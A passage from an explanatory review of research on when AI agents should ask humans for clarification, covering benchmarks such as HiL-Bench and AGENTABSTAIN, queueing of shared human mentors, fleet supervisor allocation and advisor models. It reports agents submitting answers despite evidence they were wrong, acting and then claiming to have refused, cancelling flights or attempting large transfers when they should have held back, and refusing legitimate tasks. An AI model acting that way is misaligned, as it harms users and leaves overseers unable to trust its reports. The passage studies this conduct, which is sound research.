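The agent asks through a tool called ask_human, but another language model stands in for the human and compares each question with the hidden list. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, and one that covers two gaps gets only one answer. The model accepted 91 per cent of the questions that humans had labelled relevant.

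In the table, success means that the agent solved the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 55% | 14% | 22% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 36% | 59% | 44% | 6.6 |
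| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 54% | 61% | 57% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% | 4.7 |

An agent must fill every gap to solve a task, so even fairly good recall leads to a low success rate. If an agent has an independent 61 per cent chance of filling each of four gaps, it fills all four in about 14 per cent of attempts and has about a 36 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases.

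The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. For example, when the task was to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 searched for badges of any kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many questions about databases, often too broad to count, but far fewer about code.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that wrote that a task was impossible, yet it often submitted an answer anyway. With the tool available, it had 20 database failures that involved a wrong goal or invented information. In eight of them, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. These counts are small, and a language model classified the failures.

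These habits seem to vary between GPT versions, although Trinh and colleagues regard them as stable properties of each model family. In their later results, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 53 per cent across both kinds of task, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5.4, and solved 29 per cent of tasks, compared with 9 per cent.

### Models of autumn 2026

Scores have risen steeply since then. In October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the HiL-Bench leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3, all with margins of error of four or five points. The leaderboard doesn't specify the measure. An earlier ranking, on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, used success in three attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 led it with 27.7. If the measure hasn't changed, the best score has nearly tripled.

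Since guessing rarely works on these tasks, an agent that solves 80 per cent of them must be obtaining most of the missing facts. It may also be asking many needless questions, which the success rate doesn't count. The success rate may also have risen because 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained models on them or similar ones.

The software around a model also matters. In a follow-up by Scale Labs, tuned instructions raised success from 7 to 53 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, but only from 3 to 15 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. A company that chose a model by its leaderboard score could therefore find that the product it installed behaved very differently than it expected.

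OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. That would help when a mentor answers late, if the agent correctly identifies which work can safely continue.

HiL-Bench's simulated human always has the answer and gives it in full, unlike many real people. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) studied 19 people who held facts an agent needed for planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user. The accountant might likewise say a payment "looks off" without mentioning that the supplier has changed banks.

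Zhou then adjusted the simulated user to reply more like these people and tested four frontier models on 43 tasks. With facts missing, the models' first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had every fact. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that changed the best plan, but also 32 to 41 per cent of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. This November 2026 result is a reason not to treat the high HiL-Bench scores as evidence of a general solution.

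### Knowing when not to act

An agent that can't get an answer may still need to refuse. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents refuse or ask for clarification when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software for jobs such as booking travel and managing files.

The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should go ahead in the first task, but the detail makes that wrong in the second, for example because a document's label and the official register give different years. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random scores at most 25 per cent on average.

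| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first place, but Gemini acted too readily, while Claude more often failed to complete legitimate tasks. All 17 models are older than those of autumn 2026. Language models generated the tasks. Three people each checked the same 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 per cent of them well designed.

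Agents noticed some problems much more often than others. They got both tasks right in 67 per cent of pairs where the problem was a missing tool, but in only 28 per cent where it was conflicting evidence. A payment agent with these weaknesses would be more likely to notice that it had no tool for sending a transfer than to notice that two records listed different account numbers.

In about 18 per cent of the tasks where agents should have held back, they took no critical action but didn't say that anything was wrong. In 20 per cent they went ahead, and in 2.6 per cent they acted and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated bank account didn't hold enough money.

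In 74 per cent of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the sign and carried on, so looking harder for signs would not have prevented most of these failures. Agents were also no more careful when an action would change something, holding back correctly in 59 per cent of such tasks, compared with 62 per cent of tasks that called only for a report. In the theory of asking for help, irreversible errors are a separate and more serious problem, but these agents showed no sign of treating them that way.

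### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent can have low confidence because the request leaves something out or because the task is hard. Asking the person who made the request is useful mainly in the first case. If the accountant writes "pay Acme" and there are two Acme invoices, she can quickly say which one to pay.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report the two doubts separately. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 for complete to 1 for missing critical details. It then proposes an action and rates its confidence in that action. If the first rating is 0.5 or higher, meaning at least one detail is open, the agent asks for clarification instead of acting. The method requires only a longer prompt, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't inspect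 or retrain.

Matsnev tested the new method with five models, including GPT-5.1, on online shopping and simulated household chores. Half the tasks had details removed, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". On household chores, the method's average F1 was 0.68, which was 73 per cent higher than for agents that reported only a single confidence figure and 36 per cent higher than for agents that could also see their earlier ones. On shopping, the method again had a higher F1 than both alternatives with every model, but it averaged only 0.46.

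These gains are less impressive than they sound, because when half the requests are incomplete, an agent that asks every time has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The share of cases in which the agent correctly chose whether to ask is more informative. Across the five models, it averages 68 per cent on household chores but 49 per cent on shopping, about the same as tossing a coin. One possible reason is that a request for shoes under $50 still looks complete after someone has removed the colour, while "put a mug somewhere" looks incomplete.

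The results also depend heavily on the threshold. On household chores, with a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked in 48 per cent of the cases where it should have, and 94 per cent of its requests were justified. When the threshold was raised to 0.75, it asked in only 4 per cent of the cases where it should have. It was overconfident in its own actions on every benchmark, whichever method it used.

The extra self-assessment may slightly reduce task success. Across all five models and five benchmarks, average success was 28.6 per cent when agents gave a single confidence figure and 27.0 per cent when they gave the two separate ratings. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. This might explain the difference, but a difference this small could also be chance.

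### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Earlier experiments with game-playing agents showed a different problem, in which the agent confidently pursues the wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept going. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization.

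The researchers let the agent ask a second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, what action to take next. They first tried five rules that triggered a request when the agent's probabilities over actions showed uncertainty. The agent did better with each rule than without help, but it asked mostly when it reached the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely while passing the coin.

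Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, which triggers a request for help when what the agent sees differs from what it saw in training. The detector did better than the rules based on action probabilities, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. But asking at random did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the other rules. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because they were spread throughout the level, so the agent often got guidance before its mistake.

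To test how much better an asking rule could be, two rules were trained directly on the altered game, which a designer usually couldn't do. Both did far better than random asking. The rule that saw the screen asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule that saw only the agent's internal representation asked mostly near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. This suggests that the representation didn't include the coin at all, since the agent had never needed to look for one in training. If so, a rule that relies on the agent's internal state can't detect that the coin has moved.

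*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such results hold more widely. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agent trains alone, then faces harder or altered tasks with a simulated expert available. Its score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for each step the expert handles, combined over a range of penalties. If the expert earns an average of 0.1 points per step and the penalty is half that, each step of help lowers the score by 0.05 points.

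No method had the best score in more than three environments. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Rules based on the agent's confidence did better than the anomaly detector in ten environments, the opposite of the CoinRun result. In ten environments, a rule with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best ordinary method. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary methods are too simple, because better ways of choosing among them brought little improvement. Any proposed rule ought to beat random asking at the same rate, which is easy for a designer to test.

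### Whether training helps on new tasks

In the HiL-Bench paper, Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

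This reward is lenient towards excess questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one more gap earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so the model's total reward rises even if it asks five irrelevant questions along the way. Precision, recall and task success still improved on 30 new tasks of each kind. The versions trained on databases and on code also each asked better questions in the other domain, though these gains were smaller.

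Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer is evidence for this, but the two kinds of task share the same tool, the same automated judge and the same style of gap. The model might have learned mainly to use that tool more often and to phrase questions in a way the judge accepts. Testing the model with real people, or on tasks where a wrong guess is irreversible, would help distinguish the two explanations.

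The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports on ProactiveBench, a set of tests with images in which a model may have to ask someone to move an object that blocks its view. Some of the 22 models tested seemed willing to ask, but they were just as willing to choose meaningless requests, such as "Rewind the video" when the image was a sketch. The researchers then trained two small models on about 27,000 examples, rewarding a correct answer more than a request for help, so that asking was the better choice only when the model was stuck. The two models reached 37 and 39 per cent accuracy, ahead of all 22 untrained models, and the improvement carried over to situations outside their training. The untrained models had averaged 80 per cent when the objects were in plain view.

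## Sharing one mentor among many agents

An agent that asks at the right moments still needs someone who is free to answer. The theorems assume that each agent has its own mentor, but a company with 20 payment agents is unlikely to employ 20 accountants to answer their questions.

### How many agents one mentor can serve

Suppose the accountant takes 2 minutes on average to answer a question, so she can answer 30 an hour, and each agent asks her one question an hour. In the simplest model of such a queue, M/M/1, questions arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, answer times follow an exponential distribution, and one person answers the questions in order of arrival. With N agents, she is busy for N/30 of the time, and a question waits 2N/(30 − N) minutes on average before she starts on it.

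| Agents | Share of time the mentor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Increasing the number of agents from 20 to 28 raises the number of questions by 40 per cent but makes the average wait seven times as long. With 30 agents, the queue grows without limit, even though the accountant seems to have exactly enough time to answer every question.

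The longer waits occur only if agents keep sending questions while earlier ones are pending. If each agent instead stops until it gets its answer, then works for another hour on average before asking again, the queue stays shorter because waiting agents add no questions to it. With 28 agents, the average wait is then about 6 minutes, and each agent is idle about 12 per cent of the time.

When the mentor is busy, each question also costs more because it delays the questions behind it. In the M/M/1 model, one additional question an hour adds about 16 minutes of waiting across all agents when there are 20 of them, and about seven and a half hours when there are 28. Suppose an hour of waiting costs the company $1 per agent. At the earlier prices of $2 for the accountant's time and $500 for a wrong payment, asking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 0.4 per cent. With 28 agents, a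 question costs about $9.50 including the waiting, and the threshold rises to 1.9 per cent, so an agent should pay some invoices without asking that it would have asked about if the accountant were less busy.

Some companies already make this trade. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that the customer-service agents of OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust their thresholds for passing a case to a human when staff are short. That is reasonable for a dinner reservation. But if mistakes are irreversible, it means the agents take the most risk when the fewest people are free to help, and the company would do better to hire a second accountant.

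The model also assumes that questions arrive independently. Agents with the same policy find the same situations unfamiliar, so they may all ask at once when conditions change. Suppose two banks merge and hundreds of suppliers get new account numbers on the same Monday. If all 20 agents ask within a minute, the last one waits 38 minutes and the average wait is 19 minutes, even though the accountant is free for a third of an ordinary week. It is worse if no agent asks, which happens when their shared encoding omits the account number. A thief who finds a way to deceive one agent can then use it on all of them.

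### People who already run several agents

Few people supervise 20 agents yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's software for coding and other office work, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Since the start of the year, the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. Automated classifiers estimated the length of the tasks. The researchers were OpenAI staff or paid contractors.

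Use is heavier inside the AI companies. Wilmers, Catipon, Massenkoff and McCrory studied Anthropic's staff in *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic* (October 2026). By August, agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research organizations, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The agents' hours are time spent computing and using tools, and an hour of either may produce nothing useful.

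Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. That figure can include time when the user had gone home, as well as time spent queuing for attention. Other findings suggest that human attention is scarce. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, told the researchers of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

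Answering questions is only part of this work. In some teams, reading all the output of the interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). If the accountant spent half of every hour reading her agents' work, she could answer only 15 questions an hour, and even 15 agents would overwhelm her.

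According to Wang and colleagues and Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026), Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to sort the requests and track their agents without checking each result. Exame also points out that Anthropic develops and sells the technology it is studying and that its experience may not carry over to companies that use less of it.

### Learning from one pool of answers

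One large advantage of a shared mentor is that agents can learn from the answers to each other's questions, provided they all have access to them. If the accountant tells agent 7 to hold an invoice with a forged letterhead, the other agents can learn to hold such invoices too.

The bound on queries for a single agent gives a rough idea of how much sharing reduces queries. Suppose N agents add every answer to one pool, and their N × T steps happen one after another. The pool is then equivalent to one agent running for N × T steps, so total queries grow as N × T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of input dimensions. This is an inference from a theorem that Plaut and colleagues proved for one agent. For 100 agents, the total is about 32 times one agent's queries when n = 1 and 81 times when n = 10, compared with 100 times without sharing.

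The table shows the accountant's resulting workload for 100 agents that each handle 10,000 invoices a year, if each answer takes 2 minutes. It ignores constants, as before.

| Dimensions | Queries a year, separate agents | Queries a year, shared pool | Answering time per working day, shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 658,000 | 534,000 | 71 hours |

In one dimension, sharing reduces the work from two accountants to about half of one, but in ten dimensions the reduction is only from eleven to nine. With so much space to cover, another agent's precedent is seldom close enough to use.

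The calculation does not account for simultaneous questions. When 20 agents meet the same new kind of invoice within a minute, none can use the others' answers, so the pool saves no questions unless the system recognizes the duplicates and applies one answer to all of them. The calculation also holds only if the agents need the same answers. If each agent works for a different company with its own payment rules, the right action for one may be wrong for another.

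Sharing affects safety as well as workload. In the one-dimensional example with a Littlestone dimension of 5, the bound on additive regret was 0.5 for a run of 10,000 steps. A hundred separate agents with those settings have a combined bound of 50, which guarantees nothing. If they share a pool and use the settings for a million-step run, the bound for the whole group is 0.16. But the accountant's occasional wrong answers also enter the pool, and 100 agents can copy them before anyone notices.

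### Sending people to the robots that need them

When several agents need help at once, the system must choose which one the mentor helps next. Roboticists call this problem supervisor allocation. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of it for groups of robots that learn from several humans. Companies such as Waymo and Amazon already had remote staff who took over from robots in difficulty. Earlier research had studied how to assign such staff, but mostly for robots that didn't learn from the help.

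In their model, N robots do the same kind of task separately and share one policy. Each of M people can help one robot at a time, either by steering it or by performing a "hard reset", physically rescuing a robot that has fallen or got stuck. Every action a person takes while steering is added to a common data set, which is used to train the shared policy. A scoring rule gives each robot a priority based on its current situation and the current policy. At each time step, people are assigned to robots as follows:

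1. The system scores all the robots and sorts them by priority.
2. A person in the middle of a reset finishes it, and a person who is steering a robot continues for at least a set minimum time.
3. After that minimum, the person stays if the robot still has high priority.
4. Each person who is free goes to the robot with the highest priority among those without help.
5. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if people are free.

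The minimum intervention time prevents people from jumping back and forth between robots. In simulation, a minimum of five steps gave better returns than a minimum of one or 20. With one step, people gave up control too early, and with long interventions, they kept steering robots that no longer needed them.

Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation by its return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time).

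Suppose 100 robots with ten helpers complete 800 tasks, each worth one point, and the helpers spend 20,000 steps on them. The experiments count human time in hundreds of steps, so the return is 0.1 × 800 ÷ 201, or about 0.40. If the robots completed as many tasks with half the help, it would be about 0.79. An accident lowers the return because it prevents reward and people spend time on the reset, but the measure includes no extra penalty for the damage. A payment to a thief, which no reset can undo, would count as one missing point, the same as an invoice left unprocessed. Hoque and colleagues note that in dangerous settings one might minimize failures instead.

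Their own scoring rule, C.U.R., ranks robots that need a reset first, then robots whose copies of the policy disagree, then robots with a high estimated risk of failure. For an initial period, it excludes fallen robots. The policy is so poor at that stage that a rescued robot would soon fall again, so people help more by steering the upright robots, which produces examples for all the robots to learn from.

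They tested this with 100 simulated robots over 10,000 steps. The three tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The ten "humans" were programs that had already mastered the tasks. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other allocation rules throughout training, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The researchers then ran the robots for another 10,000 steps without any intervention. The table shows how many tasks were completed in that second run.

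| Task | Trained only on initial recordings | People sent to robots at random | People sent by disagreement, then resets | C.U.R. | The expert program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0 | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 33 | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube | 70 | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

Learning from live help made a very large difference on every task, but the choice of allocation rule mattered less than the headline figure suggests. With random allocation, the robots learned nearly as much as with C.U.R. on two-legged walking and more on the cube. Asking at random had also been competitive in the tests of single agents. The robots received about the same total amount of help under both rules, so C.U.R.'s advantage came mainly from using that help well during training.

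The number of people affected the results as the queue model would suggest. With one person for 100 walking robots, the robots fell faster than the person could pick them up, and many lay idle. More people completed more tasks, but 50 people achieved hardly more than 25, and the return on human effort was highest with ten.

C.U.R. again did best on real robots, but only by a narrow margin. Two members of the research team supervised four robot arms, partly over the internet, while each arm pushed a small cube to a target. Hoque and colleagues suspect that risk was harder to judge from camera images than in simulation. They also note that when two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, so the robot's copies can disagree about which push to make even when it needs no help.

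### Mentors who do things differently

That last difficulty grows with the number of mentors. Suppose one accountant always holds a suspicious invoice, while her colleague rejects it and asks the supplier for a new one. Either choice keeps the money safe, but if an agent learns from both, its copies may split between "hold" and "reject", causing it to call for help every time. In robots, where an action is often a direction of movement, averaging the two mentors is even worse. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average action steers the robot straight into it.

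*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a policy that scores every possible action instead of producing a single one. The score, called an energy, is low for actions that resemble what some mentor did in a similar situation, so two quite different actions can both have low energy. The system trains two such models on different samples of the data and compares their whole probability distributions over actions using the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

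For the suspicious invoice, one model might give "hold" and "reject" 50 per cent each, and the other might give them 60 and 40. The divergence is about 0.04, so the agent can go ahead with either action. For an unfamiliar invoice, one model might give 90 and 10 and the other 10 and 90. The divergence is about 3.5, so the agent should ask the mentor. A system that compared only one chosen action from each model could find a disagreement in both cases.

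In one simulation, robots had to stack one cube on another, and the ten supervising programs fell into four groups that each gripped the cube by a different face. Over the trial, the robots completed about 27 stacks with IIFL and seven with a conventional policy and measure of disagreement. They completed none when the system sent supervisors to robots at random. Datta and colleagues also repeated the experiment with four real arms, adding an obstacle that one person preferred to go round clockwise and the other anticlockwise. IIFL achieved 36 successes per trial, the conventional method achieved seven, and a version of the new policy that learned only from recordings achieved 20. But IIFL needed about as many resets as the recordings-only version, so it hadn't learned to avoid collisions.

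The method needs about 18 times as much computation for training and 82 times as much for choosing an action. It also assumes that every mentor is right or nearly right. If one accountant would pay an invoice and another would hold it because she suspects fraud, an agent that treats both choices as acceptable will sometimes pay fraudulent invoices. The theorems about catastrophe don't cover this case either, because they assume one mentor with a fixed policy rather than two who disagree and take turns answering.

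### Why scoring each agent separately can fail

Fleet-DAgger's priority depends only on the robot's own situation and the shared policy. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues took a more mathematical approach to this kind of ranking in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance* (2022). They treated each robot as one arm of a restless bandit, a standard problem in which many processes keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them, and the decision-maker can attend to only a few at a time. Wang and colleagues report that they derived conditions for using a Whittle index, the charge per step of an operator's time at which helping a given robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. Operators then help the robots with the highest indices.

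Indices are attractive because the designer can compute them for each robot separately. If 100 robots can each be in ten states, the group has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, but the designer has to compute only 1,000 indices. The robots in this model don't learn from the help they get.

Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of this kind is always optimal if agents can also look for answers themselves. In their model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send a question to the human, who is available with some fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. While the question is pending, the agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds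 the answer. The aim is to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

A failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose the fact has a 60 per cent chance of being in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure and 14 per cent after two.

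Their counterexample has three agents whose only remaining task is to obtain the missing fact. The human is always available, and one search shows whether the fact is in the records.

| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first. The expected total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 if she starts with B. B will probably have to wait another period, but that delay adds little to the total. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, at an expected total cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 if she starts with A. A will probably find its own answer while she deals with B, which leaves her free to answer C in the next period. If she starts with A, there is a 90 per cent chance that both B and C will still be waiting for her.

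Nothing about A or B has changed between the two cases. A score computed from each agent's own situation would have to rank A above B in the first case and below B in the second, which is impossible.

The number of questions is also a misleading measure of how well agents use the human's time. In the model, an agent with other work may do best to ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it works, but an agent with no other work may do best to search first. With one set of costs, the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one more unit of other work. The payment agent should therefore ask about a changed account number before it checks the invoice's arithmetic, even though a search might make the question unnecessary. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number the human answers while lowering the total cost.

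### Pricing the mentor's attention in pairs

The exact solution for a whole group takes too much computation for more than a few agents. Wang and colleagues therefore build an estimate from problems small enough to solve exactly. For each task, they calculate the lowest expected cost if that task had a human to itself. For each pair of tasks, they calculate the lowest expected cost if the two shared one human, then subtract the two separate costs. The difference, the "pairwise price of shared attention", is the extra expected cost of sharing one human between the two tasks.

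Suppose three agents can only get their answers from the accountant, who is available half the time, and their delays cost 4, 1 and 0.5 per period. She answers the most expensive first. Each answer takes an average of two periods, so in any pair the cheaper task waits two extra periods. The three prices are:

- 2 × 1 = 2 for the first and second tasks,
- 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first and third,
- 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the second and third.

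They add up to 4. In the actual queue, the second task loses 2 by waiting two extra periods and the third loses 2 by waiting four, so the estimate is exact.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) uses these cost estimates to choose what everyone does in each period. It picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated cost of the situation likely to result. A group of 48 tasks has 1,128 pairs. After about a second of preparation, each decision takes 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

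PCP is exactly optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. With more, Wang and colleagues guarantee that it is within a factor of two of the optimum if no remaining search can succeed and every missing fact must therefore come from the human. When searches can still succeed, they have only a test that certifies individual cases after the fact, and it takes about as much computation as solving the problem exactly. Whether a general guarantee exists in this setting is an open question.

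On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was far below twice the optimum. It was 0.07 per cent above the optimum on average and 1.87 per cent above at worst. The average cost was 18 per cent lower than with a rule where agents always ask and the most urgent question comes first, 31 per cent lower than with asking in random order, and 29 per cent lower than with searching once before asking.

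Most of that saving came from planning each task sensibly, and little came from the pairwise prices. A policy that planned each task as if it had its own human was within 1.24 per cent of the optimum on average. The prices mattered more in larger groups, where PCP's saving over that simpler policy rose from 2 per cent with four tasks to 12 per cent with 48. They also made PCP more sensitive to the designer underestimating how often the human was available, and in that case the simpler policy did slightly better.

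Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on real language-model agents running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. A search returned six documents, which might include the true deadline or only decoys such as drafts and outdated versions. The researchers used a script in place of the human. They tested ten groups of four agents in each of four settings.

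When searches were expensive and the human was always available, PCP, the simpler policy and always asking had the same cost, because agents did best to ask every question immediately. When searches were expensive and the human was available only a quarter of the time, PCP's cost was 11 per cent lower than that of either other policy. It asked three questions per group instead of four. A search cost the agent that made it more than it saved that agent, but it could free the human to help the others. The average saving was close to the 9 per cent that the model predicted, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only ten groups and the standard deviation between them was 27 percentage points.

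The agents made no errors in this study, choosing the right supplier all 640 times and rejecting all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline. That fits the model's most important assumption, which is that every answer and every successful search is correct and no agent acts on a guess. Under that assumption, asking fewer questions can only cause delay. But a payment agent's records may be fraudulent. If a thief has sent a letter with a new account number, a search for the supplier's latest details will find that number, and the agent will withdraw the question that would have exposed the fraud. Wang and colleagues list outdated records and agents that guess among the things a later model should include.

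### Advisor models in the mentor's place

Training a second model to answer some of the questions would also reduce the accountant's load. If it could answer 80 per cent of them, she could serve 100 agents instead of 20 with the same average wait of 4 minutes. People have already begun to use models this way informally. In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, an earlier study of the company's staff, employees said they now went to Claude first with questions they used to take to colleagues.

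*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Caddie for training such an advisor. The training system stops an agent at a random point in a task, and the advisor writes 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continues the task separately with each one. Advice that leads to success earns a reward, and the advisor learns to write more like it, while the agent doesn't change. Nobody has to write model answers or grade individual steps. When the advisor is in use, the agent decides when to consult it, up to three times per task.

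The advisor was a small model with four billion parameters. With its help, an agent of the same size answered 47 per cent of a set of multi-step questions correctly, up from 22 per cent, and completed 50 per cent of simulated household tasks, up from 24 per cent. The advisor for the questions also helped much larger models that had not been used in its training. Kimi K3's score, for instance, rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Some of the benefit carried over to simulated customer service, where one version of the advisor raised a mid-sized model's success on retail tasks from 50 to 58 per cent.

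Advice could also do harm. Another version of the advisor lowered the mid-sized model's success on web research from 49 to 45 per cent. When Polezhaev and colleagues told Kimi K3 to act as the advisor without training it for the role, the mid-sized model's success on airline tasks fell from 74 to 63 per cent. A capable model is therefore not necessarily a good mentor, and an agent may be unable to tell when the advice is harmful.

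The training also depends on knowing whether each task succeeded. A program can check a quiz answer within seconds, but if a payment goes to a thief, the supplier may not complain for weeks, and some losses may never be discovered. An advisor that learned to treat payments without complaints as successes could recommend some payments that the accountant would have stopped.

Someone then has to check the advisor. Suppose 100 agents each ask one question an hour for eight hours, and the advisor answers 640 of the 800. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the advisor gives about 160 dangerous answers in a working year. The accountant could review a random 2 per cent of its answers in less than half an hour a day, but she would come across a dangerous one only about once every 78 working days. By then, agents that share a pool of answers could have repeatedly copied the dangerous answers she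 hadn't reviewed.

The advisor could instead pass difficult questions on to the mentor. It must then recognize what it doesn't know, which was the agents' original problem, and it may miss the same things they do. In the Caddie experiments, the advisor and the smallest agent started from the same model. If neither notices that an account number has changed, the agent has no reason to ask, and if it asks anyway, the advisor has no reason to object.

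## Deciding when an agent needs less supervision

An advisor model reduces the accountant's work by answering questions for her. The company can also let an agent that has done well make more decisions without asking anyone. The usual evidence for doing this is a record of work without serious errors, but such a record is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the payment agent handles 300 invoices without a wrong payment. If it failed independently on 1 per cent of invoices, it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of such a record (0.99 to the power 300). The record therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. After N clean trials, the highest failure rate not ruled out, ε, satisfies (1 − ε)^N = 0.05, so ε is roughly 3/N. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use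 this formula to argue against the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten approvals can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

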